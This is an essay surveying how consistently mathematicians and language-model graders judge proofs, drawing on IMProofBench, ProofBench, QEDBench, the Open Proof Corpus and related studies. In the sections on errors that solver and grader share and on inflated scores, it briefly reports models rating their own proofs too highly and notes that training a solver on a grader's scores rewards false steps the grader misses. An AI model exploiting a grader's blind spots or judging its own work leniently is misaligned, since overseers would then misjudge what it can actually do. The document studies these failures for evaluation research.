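Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, measured how far mathematicians agree when they grade AI solutions to research-level problems. The benchmark has 77 private problems. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades the solutions to it, without knowing which model wrote which. The main score rates progress as 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (major) or 3 (a complete solution). Graders also answer eight yes-or-no questions about errors and achievements.

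For the reliability study, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The progress scores matched exactly in 81 pairs (56.2%) and were within one point of each other in 129 (89.6%). Cohen's kappa was 0.40.

If that is the unweighted kappa, it implies a chance agreement of about 27%, close to the 25% that four equally common scores would produce. So the kappa is low because the graders differed, not because nearly all the solutions got the same score.

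The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because random ratings on a four-point scale with equally common scores would fall within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. Raters who differ by one point can also disagree about whether a solution is complete, since a 2 is incomplete and a 3 is complete. This distinction determines the benchmark's headline result, the share of complete solutions (an estimated 49% for GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models). The 144 pairs also come from only 18 problems, so a few contentious problems could have changed these figures a lot.

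Agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied widely:

| Question | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the solution show an understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Would the solution be useful to someone? | 75.9% |
| Does it invent theorems, papers or results? | 74.4% |
| Does it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a miscalculation? | 70.4% |
| Does it show creative insight? | 68.9% |
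| Is any of its logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

Graders agreed most on whether the end result was right and least on whether the logic was wrong, the question closest to validity. These figures exclude every pair in which either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", so they probably overstate agreement on the harder cases.

These agreement figures are also raw percentages, so they depend on how often graders say yes. In the benchmark's main grading, 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions had a logical error. If graders in the reliability study said yes at that rate, 66.7% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.32. Raw agreement is higher on the question about invented results, but graders found these in under 20% of solutions in the main grading. At a rate of 20%, 74.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20, so after correcting for chance, graders may agree less on this question than on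 the one about logical errors.

Schmitt and colleagues inspected the discrepancies and found that the second grader had sometimes marked a solution as incorrect without knowing that a result it cited exists and applies. They expect this to happen much less in the benchmark's real grading, because problem authors know their own problems better. That seems likely, but they did not measure how often an author would agree with an equally expert colleague.

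Graders can also accept flawed solutions, because many of these contained just one false claim or simplifying assumption, stated confidently and sometimes presented as a "well-known result".

### Whether mathematicians share a standard

People often used to say that mathematicians don't disagree about proofs. *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) collects several such claims, including Gian-Carlo Rota's remark that a sequence of steps "is either a proof, or it is gibberish".

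The claim that mathematicians agree on whether a proof is valid did not hold up well when researchers tested it. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock describe a 2008 study in which eight research mathematicians judged four fairly simple arguments in number theory. They were unanimous about two, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the last. Only three of the 32 votes were dissents, but they reduce pairwise agreement to 83% (93 of 112 pairs). In their own eye-tracking study of mathematicians checking purported proofs, Inglis and Alcock again found that the mathematicians sometimes seemed to disagree about short ones.

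None of this shows whether the dissenters had different standards or had just made mistakes. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, offer better evidence. They asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and their verdicts differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

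The researchers then showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict. If they had merely overlooked a flaw, pointing it out should have changed many minds. They seem to have understood the objection but did not think it disqualified the proof.

Inglis and colleagues take this as a sign that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argues that the data do not support the stronger conclusion that there is no objective standard of what counts as a proof. I think that's right, since people can apply different standards even if one of them is correct. But a benchmark's designer still has to deal with the weaker conclusion, because its graders will bring their own standards. We can't tell from one calculus argument how often those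 standards lead to different verdicts.

Other surveys suggest that agreement depends on the kind of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their view. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39% the visual one, while agreement on the other three was over 98%.

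Weber found a similar pattern in a survey of 108 mathematicians, who were told to assume that every statement in the argument was true and every calculation correct. Missed errors therefore couldn't explain their disagreements, which had to be about what kinds of reasoning are acceptable. They agreed very well about a standard proof. They also agreed about the argument of a student who tried to show that n² is odd for every odd n by checking 1, 3 and 5 and declaring that the pattern would continue. They disagreed about arguments that had some of the usual features of a proof but not others.

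Experts can recognize a valid proof, and they agree very closely when an argument is complete and conventional or when it is hopeless. An AI-generated proof with a missing step falls between these cases, so experts may agree less about it.

### Why gaps divide experts

Inglis and Alcock divide checking a step into three tasks. The reader has to notice that the step needs a justification the text doesn't give, work out which justification the author intended, and judge whether it is correct. Experts can disagree on any of these. In the gapped argument about n³−n, one rater may see nothing missing and call the argument valid, another may notice the omitted rule and call it gapped, and a third may suspect that the author intended a false rule and call it broken.

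Readers don't always reconstruct the author's reasoning. The 2008 study found that mathematicians sometimes convinced themselves that a step was valid by trying examples or constructing an informal argument. Two mathematicians could therefore accept the same step when only one knew how to prove it.

Under Fallis's 2003 taxonomy, verdicts on gaps in a proof depend partly on what the author knew or had checked. Hamami's more precise version adds that when an author omits a step to save space, readers must be able to fill it in easily from their shared background knowledge. Specialists can therefore judge an omission harmless while a mathematician from a neighbouring field judges it serious, without either misreading the proof.

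Hamami also describes gaps that appear when someone judges a proof from one mathematical practice by the standards of another. Euclid's readers accepted some inferences from diagrams that mathematicians now regard as gaps. Pure and applied mathematics can count as different practices, which would fit the finding that applied mathematicians were more willing to accept the calculus argument.

Even in their own field, mathematicians don't expect to fill every gap in a proof. Weber asked participants to imagine hearing from a respected colleague that Smith had proved a conjecture. On average, they put the probability that they could fill any gap in Smith's proof at 78%, and 14% of them put it at 50% or less. If "valid" means complete enough for the intended reader to check, an accepted proof may not be valid for a sizeable minority of experts in its own area.

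Journal refereeing shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other documents. Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Much more often they say that a proof lacks detail or that they cannot follow a step, and they may not know whether the problem is in the proof or in their own understanding. One referee wrote in a second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!"

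Greiffenhagen also reports Andersen's finding that referees typically don't check every detail of a proof. They compare the result with what they already know and look closely at whatever seems surprising or suspicious. Experts find different things surprising, so they will inspect different steps of the same proof. An error in a step that looks plausible to everyone may go unnoticed however many experts read the proof.

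Andersen also found that referees take an author's reputation into account. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that the researchers attributed to either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. Hiding which model wrote a proof, as Schmitt and colleagues do, prevents graders from favouring one model over another, but graders may still differ in how much benefit of the doubt they think an AI author deserves.

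A referee can ask a human author questions. Nick Katz, who refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, kept emailing Wiles questions. Greiffenhagen recounts that Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed while attending Wiles's lectures on the proof. Benchmark graders usually have no author to ask, so they have to guess how an author would have answered their questions.

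### Missed errors and differing standards

Two raters can disagree because one has missed an error, or because they have noticed the same things but weigh them differently. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found examples of both in an undergraduate course with proof assignments. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded 30 students' answers to a five-part question. They chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 86.67% of the time, with agreement ranging from 70% to 100% across the parts. They often disagreed because one had missed an error. A language model that graded the same answers often found the same mistakes as the teaching assistants but rated them as more serious, and it took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed.

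A single overall score can't separate these causes, but graders can also record the exact step they object to and, separately, how serious they think the problem is. If only one grader lists an error, the researchers can show it to the other. A changed verdict suggests that the second grader had missed the error. If the verdict stays the same, that suggests a different standard, although stubbornness would look much the same.

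Double grading works well for catching errors that one grader would miss. If two graders each independently miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the error is in a step that everyone finds plausible. Double grading also produces more false alarms. If each grader independently objects to 10% of valid proofs, at least one will object to 19% of them, so rejecting every proof that either grader objects to would be a bad rule.

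Discussion can settle disagreements caused by a missed error or a doubted citation, because checking a specific objection is much easier than finding it. A grader who missed a division by zero can see it once a colleague points to the line, and a grader who doubted a citation can look up the theorem. Discussion seems to help much less when graders hold different standards. In the calculus study, most of those who had accepted the argument still accepted it after hearing the objection. If graders in a meeting converge on a standard, it may be because one of them is more senior or more stubborn. Agreement should be calculated from the scores graders gave before the discussion, since later scores are no longer independent.

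In adjudication, a third expert or an editor decides the disputed cases. If the graders disagree because one of them missed an error, the adjudicator can usually settle the matter by checking the disputed step. If they disagree because their standards differ, the adjudicator's own standard replaces both of theirs. That makes the final scores more consistent, particularly if the same person decides every case, but a stricter adjudicator would have produced different scores that were just as consistent.

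Writing the rules before grading is a better remedy for differing standards. The rules can specify the intended reader, which results a proof may cite without proving them, and how much work a repair may take before the proof fails, which First Proof's referees had to ask their editors about. Readers can then see which standard was used, though the rules don't show that it was the right one. Philosophical arguments need further rules, because raters may also reject the premises.

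Some disputes belong to neither category, at least for a while. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks examining a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe it was correct but could not find a mistake. A third rater might not have helped. The accurate verdict on such a proof is "undecided", and a rating scale should allow it, because raters forced to choose between "gapped" and "broken" would have to guess, and their guess would be recorded as a finding.

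### The ceiling on automatic graders

Researchers usually test an automatic grader by comparing its scores with those of experts. Because experts differ, even an ideal grader can't agree with all of them. Suppose 70% of experts would accept a proof with a gap and 30% would reject it. If the grader must give one verdict, its best choice is to accept the proof, which will match a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. Over a whole set of proofs, the highest agreement rate a grader can expect with a randomly chosen expert is the average share of experts who hold the most common verdict on each proof.

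In the 2008 study of eight mathematicians, a grader that always gave the majority verdict would have matched 29 of the 32 individual verdicts, or 91%. The mathematicians agreed with one another less often, 83% of the time, because a comparison between two experts includes the idiosyncrasies of both. A machine can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, though people often treat agreement between humans as the upper limit.

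The agreement between experts puts bounds on the ceiling. For a single proof, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of experts who give each verdict, and let m be the largest share. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at least m² and at most m. So if random pairs of experts agree with probability a over the whole set of proofs, the ceiling lies between a and √a.

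For the progress scores in IMProofBench, a is 0.562, so the ceiling is between 56% and 75%. An automatic grader that matched these graders' scores exactly 70% of the time could therefore be close to the best possible. The range is approximate because the graders were not drawn at random from a single pool, and a grader could match the problems' authors more often if the authors are more consistent. The same rule gives a ceiling between 87% and 93% for the teaching assistants, who agreed 86.67% of the time.

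When experts disagree because they miss errors, the ceiling on agreement can also hide a grader that is more accurate than they are. The two raters who were each wrong on 10% of proofs agreed with each other on 82%. A perfect grader would match either of them on only 90% of proofs. A grader that is wrong on 5%, half as often as the experts, would match either of them on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. Someone who took an expert's scores as the truth would conclude that this grader is wrong on 14% of proofs.

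Better labels raise this ceiling. If three such experts vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of proofs, so a perfect grader would match it 97.2% of the time. Voting helps less when experts' standards differ. On the proof that divides experts 70 to 30, a grader can match the majority label every time, but that label would treat a verdict shared by 30% of experts as an error. Keeping the individual ratings avoids this.

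All of these calculations assume that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A model trained on one expert's scores may learn to reject every unproved lemma because that expert does. It can then agree with that expert more often than the ceiling for a randomly chosen expert, without being any better at judging validity. Conversely, if most experts overlook the same false citation, a grader that catches it will agree with them less. To distinguish these cases, an expert has to recheck the disputed steps in the proofs where the grader and the original raters disagree.

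## Language models as graders of proofs

For *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours in total grading some 1,300 university-level proofs, or about three-quarters of an hour per proof. Grayzel found in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) that a cheap language model can grade a competition proof for less than a fifth of a cent. Developers therefore use model graders when they need thousands of grades, such as to compare systems or to pick the best of many attempts at a problem.

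Using language models to grade proofs is a recent practice. In May 2025, *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems, still considered automated grading insufficient for proofs and relied on human experts. Much of the research on model graders used 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced them, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing ways of building a grader.

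### From proof to score

The simplest way to grade a proof with a language model is to give the model the problem and the proof and ask for a score. The model needs the problem because a flawless argument may prove something else, such as a special case. One prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, is nearly this simple. It requires the model to return an integer from 0 to 7, a step-by-step assessment and a list of errors, which must be empty if the score is 7. The list is useful because a person can check one alleged error much faster than a whole proof.

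Many graders also receive a reference solution, which shows one way to prove the result, so the grader does not have to solve the problem. Some also get a marking scheme. One scheme in ProofBench, for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem about polynomials, gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a pigeonhole argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for the lemma that finishes the proof. A solution that stops after the pigeonhole argument can earn at most three points.

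Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured what each input adds to a model's grading. They built ProofBench from 145 problems from six competitions and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write one proof per problem, 435 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. Five experts then scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using the schemes as a guide and giving credit for valid alternative approaches.

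Six models graded the same proofs with different inputs. These are the results for o3, the most accurate of the six. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score.

| Extra input | Mean absolute error | Average bias | Within one point of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
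| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

All six models graded better with the marking scheme than with the reference solution, and five of them did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both.

Without either input, o3 scored bad proofs, those that experts had given 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high. It scored good proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with both inputs. Ma and colleagues think that a grader without this context has trouble judging how much progress a solution has made, which would explain why its scores bunch together.

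The scheme helps partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its scores moved away from the experts'. The original scheme gave the grader the standard these experts had applied, which improves agreement with them but doesn't make the grader better at finding errors.

The last step is to run the grader several times and combine the scores. ProofGrader, the design that Ma and colleagues settled on, runs o3 five times with both inputs and takes the median. This reduced the mean absolute error from an average of 0.981 for single runs to 0.926. The share of scores within one point of the experts' rose from 75.5% to 77.7%, compared with 87.5% when two experts scored the same proof. Taking the median reduces random variation between runs, but if all five runs miss the same false lemma, the median will too.

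More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. Ma and colleagues asked models for a verdict and a list of errors, then for a score in a second pass. This lowered the scoring error of o4-mini, a weaker model, from 1.37 to 1.25, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

### Partial credit

A grader can also choose among several attempts at a problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and three experts scored all 464. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score, the "human oracle", would have averaged 4.62 out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and those of a binary grader, which only labelled each proof correct or incorrect, averaged 2.48. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the oracle.

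Partial credit helps because it breaks ties. Suppose experts would give one of the 16 proofs a 5, three of them a 3 and the other twelve a 0. A binary grader that never makes a mistake will label all 16 incorrect and have to choose at random, for an expected score of 14/16, or about 0.9. A grader that scores from 0 to 7 can pick the 5. On hard problems, where often no attempt is complete, even a perfectly accurate binary grader can therefore select poorly.

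This test also favours partial credit, because it counts a 5 as most of a success. *The Open Proof Corpus* used a stricter measure, whether humans marked the chosen proof correct. In its test, o4-mini chose among eight of its own proofs. When it chose by binary labels or 0–7 scores, having more than about five candidates didn't help. These standard methods raised the success rate from 26% to 36%, while comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. Ma and colleagues instead found that ProofGrader beat pairwise comparison, possibly because ProofGrader had a marking scheme for every problem.

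Partial credit is only useful if the grader awards it accurately, and early graders did not. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only competition problems and AI solutions to grade. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave a score below 3, even to solutions that had earned nothing. On solutions from MathArena, its mean absolute error was 2.32. Giving every solution the average human score would have produced a smaller error of 1.87. Gemini's scores still had a correlation of 0.66 with the human scores, because a constant shift does not affect correlation.

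Mahdavi and colleagues then divided grading into five steps. The model groups known human solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the candidate, breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides seven points among them to form a rubric, and then grades. Adding a similar reference solution without the rubric reduced the error only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.27. With the rubric, the error fell to 1.49, and a version that awards points for reaching particular intermediate results reduced it to 1.26. Running the one-step grader repeatedly and averaging gave no consistent gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

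A more recent test suggests that assigning partial credit is still difficult for models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that should lower the score by particular numbers of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions and agreed with each other at a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that well.

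Their own grader, MABGrader, starts by having a model write a defence of every possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair these defences are, over many rounds. In each round it rates the score *g* with the highest value of

average rating of *g* + *c* √(2 ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the round, *N* is the number of times it has already rated *g*, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term is large for scores that it has seldom rated, so the procedure gives each score a chance and then concentrates on the plausible ones. MABGrader improved the weighted kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader. But six problems are a small sample, and errors planted to match a marking scheme may differ from those that models make on their own.

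### Averages and single grades

A grader can rank AI systems well even if its individual grades are unreliable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and grading guidelines. It graded 840 solutions by 14 models, and its average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 internal systems.

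Results on IMO-GradingBench, another part of the same suite, look much less encouraging. It has 1,000 solutions, sorted by experts' scores into four categories of roughly equal size, from incorrect to correct. The best model, o3, put 54.0% of them in the right category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put 44.3%. Guessing would get about 25% right.

The graders in this second test had no reference solution or guidelines, which explains some of the difference. Averaging explains much of the rest. If a grader's errors on single proofs are independent and typically about 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs is about 2/√30, or 0.37 points. The models' average scores on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 out of 7, so an error of that size would seldom change the models' ranking much. But an accurate average is little evidence that the grade for any one proof is right. Luong and colleagues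 found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, and they recommend using it alongside human graders.

### Passing and failing proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. On 112 of these problems, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer reduced o3's accuracy by almost 30% but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the problem had not been solved, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

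GPT-5 graded proofs well on this data, but GPT-4.1 did not. On 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time with one run and 90.8% with a majority vote over five. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong on about 5% of proofs if their errors were independent. On the same assumption, GPT-5's majority vote was also wrong on about 5%, making it roughly as accurate as a human judge. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

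A reference solution made little difference here, changing the accuracy of eight graders by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points and GPT-5's by −0.3. References may matter more for partial credit, because a grader can often see that a step is false without knowing how much of the solution still deserves credit.

In August 2026 Grayzel compared cheap and expensive graders on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. Each grader had a reference solution but no marking scheme, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7.

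| Grader | Agreement with humans on passing | Kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The best cheap graders were about as good as the expensive ones at roughly a hundredth to a fortieth of the cost. The order of the top graders means little, because GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, and the best of the three cheap models depended on the dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on the full set of 1,000 solutions, and Gemma-4-31B led on ProofBench. On the 200 solutions, the expensive models tracked the full range of human scores slightly better.

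The voting rule had a more consistent effect. When two of the three cheap graders had to pass a proof, the panel accepted 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, and humans had passed 74% of those it accepted. Requiring all three to pass it changed these figures to 78% and 86%. Someone who wants to build on a proof should probably require unanimity, while someone searching for rare successes might prefer a majority.

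Even the unanimous rule passed 45 proofs that humans had failed, or about one in seven of those it accepted. Humans had given 32 of the 45 a score of 4 or 5. The graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to score a mostly correct proof with a gap as either a clear failure or a pass. Grayzel asked GPT-5.5 to regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous panel and the humans disagreed, including some that only the panel had passed and some that only the humans had passed. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decision typically depended on a question of standards, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

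### Grading without a reference solution

These results may not carry over to new mathematics, which has no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested six models on competition proofs without references. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models were also up to 25% less likely to return the same verdict on the same proof three times in a row. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution had closed this gap because a weak grader that has one needs to work out less itself.

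The study describes two ways in which graders miss errors. Sometimes the grader repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. Given "divisible by 2 and by 6, hence by 12", for example, it might also multiply the two numbers. In other cases it fills in a missing argument itself and never reports the gap. This is harmless if the proof omitted only the rule about common factors, but it can be a serious mistake if the omitted step was the whole difficulty of the problem.

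One prompt makes use of the second failure by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was not trivial. First Proof's editors gave their referees a similar test. The strictest single prompt identified 108 of 140 known errors, while a set of 12 prompts together found nearly all of them. GPT-5 Mini had labelled those errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels.

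Prompting a model to look hard for errors also makes it reject good proofs, up to 37.3% of them in this study. The final version therefore calls the model 12 times, using eight prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls result in approval. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. Varying the prompts can help more than repeating one because a model tends to miss different errors under different prompts.

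### Inflated scores and fluent text

QEDBench tests graders as well as solvers. It has 272 problems in ten subjects at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Five models attempted every problem, and experts who had published in the relevant field scored the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded all five solvers' proofs, so readers can tell whether a high score reflects a lenient grader or a strong solver.

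A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that experts failed, and even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of them.

Score inflation varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max inflated scores most in combinatorics, by an average of 0.36 and 0.30 respectively. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by an average of 0.20 and 0.18 in their worst subjects. Some graders were too harsh in complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think these graders penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that specialists leave out.

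A model can pass about the same share of proofs as experts do and still misjudge many of them. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, the closest to the experts' rate, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors made up 12.8% and 8.3% of all the proofs, respectively, and partly cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

The graders used two rubrics. The expert rubric lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course-specific one penalizes using advanced theorems without deriving them. The human scores followed only the expert rubric, so a grader that applied the course-specific rubric should have agreed with them less. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. However, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* a stricter step-by-step prompt reduced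 GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mostly by making it reject correct proofs. Making a model stricter in general may be easier than making it apply a particular standard.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the models favour proofs that look mathematical. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max favoured proofs dense with LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Even for the first two models, formatting explains very little of the inflation, since the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17 and account for less than 3% of the variation.

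Plausible structure seems to be a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 solutions that ProofGrader and experts had graded differently. ProofGrader had given some of them credit for following the outline of the marking scheme or using sophisticated machinery, even though their central claims were false. It also often mistook fatal errors for gaps in justification.

Older graders can be lenient too. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's answers, while human experts accepted 12%. *GTBench* suggests that GPT-4o was too generous to short proofs that were plausible but wrong. GPT-4o was harsher than the experts on Claude Sonnet 4.6's longer answers, accepting 9% to their 18%, so it did not simply reward length.

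### Errors that solver and grader share

A model that grades its own proof may miss a mistake it already missed while writing it. In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own. Three of the four models in this comparison were least accurate on their own work. On ProofBench, Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low.

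All three graders in the ProofBench comparison overrated Gemini's proofs, o3 by 0.31 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.96, so Gemini's high scores for its own proofs are not clear evidence of favouritism. Some of Gemini's errors must have been hard for all three graders to detect. After adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found a negligible advantage for a model's own family, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

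Using a grader from another developer is a sensible precaution, but the grader and solver may still make the same mistakes. Training a solver on a grader's scores increases this risk, because it rewards any false step that the grader reliably misses.

Human graders who use a model's help can also miss the errors that the model misses. Partway through grading for the Open Proof Corpus, the judges began receiving summaries from o4-mini that pointed out possible problems. They said the summaries helped them find errors, and their rate of agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly. This is some evidence against bias, but the comparison would not reveal errors that both o4-mini and the judges missed.

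### Locating the first faulty step

A grader can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, so *FaithSieve* (2026) reports two figures. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the grader correctly classifies as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the grader to name the first erroneous step of an invalid proof. For example, if a grader classifies all 100 proofs correctly but names the wrong step in 20 of the 50 invalid ones, its binary accuracy is 100% and its exact accuracy is 80%.

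Asking a grader only for the first error in a proof avoids disagreement about how to mark the later steps. Suppose a proof says "divisible by 2 and by 6, hence by 12, hence by 4". The last inference is valid, but it starts from an unproved claim. *LeanPRM* (2026), which produces proofs with a label on every step, would mark that inference incorrect because it comes after a failure. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) instructs its grader not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. Under both conventions, the first error is the step to 12.

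*FaithSieve* and the prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* could give different verdicts on a proof with a harmless false remark, such as the claim that exactly one of n−1, n and n+1 is even. *FaithSieve* identifies the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, so it would pass over this claim if nothing depended on it. The prompt counts any unjustified or false assumption as an error.

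That study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to locate errors, with a reference solution for comparison. The researchers first delete the solver's statements of confidence so that a confident tone cannot influence the verdict. In *LeanPRM*'s incorrect proofs, the first failure was most often an unjustified assumption, which a grader can easily miss if it tends to fill in missing steps itself.

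Barkallah and colleagues use three benchmarks that mark where the errors are. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-generated proofs of competition problems, with a label on every step. ArxivMathGradingBench has 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. FirstProofGradingBench has 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, and experts had identified 24 errors in them.

In Block Verification, a model rewrites a proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In another call, a model decides which objections matter and matches them to steps in the original proof. Because each check involves only a little text, the modules of a long proof should be no harder to check than those of a short one.

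In tests with GPT-5.4 mini, Block Verification and an ordinary grading prompt both found around 90% of the faulty steps in Hard2Verify, but Block Verification raised fewer false alarms. It also found considerably more errors in the longer research papers. The false-alarm counts for those papers are upper limits, because some of the alarms may point to real errors that the authors never reported.

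These results combine up to eight runs, and an objection in any one of them counts. As with double grading by people, this catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

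## Translating an argument into a formal language and checking it

Block Verification splits a proof into short modules, but a language model still judges each one. If someone translates a module into a formal language, software can check it mechanically. Errors can then occur in choosing the premises, translating the module or interpreting the result.

### From a step to a rating

The procedure has five stages:

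1. Split the argument into inferences, each with one conclusion.
2. List the premises of each inference, including earlier results and any background knowledge the rater allows.
3. Translate the premises and the conclusion into a formal language.
4. Use a program to test whether the conclusion follows from the premises.
5. Turn the program's result into a rating.

A logic solver such as Z3 can carry out the fourth stage. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a situation in which they are all true. If it proves that none exists, the conclusion follows. If it finds one, that situation is a counterexample, because the premises hold in it and the conclusion doesn't. The solver may also stop without an answer.

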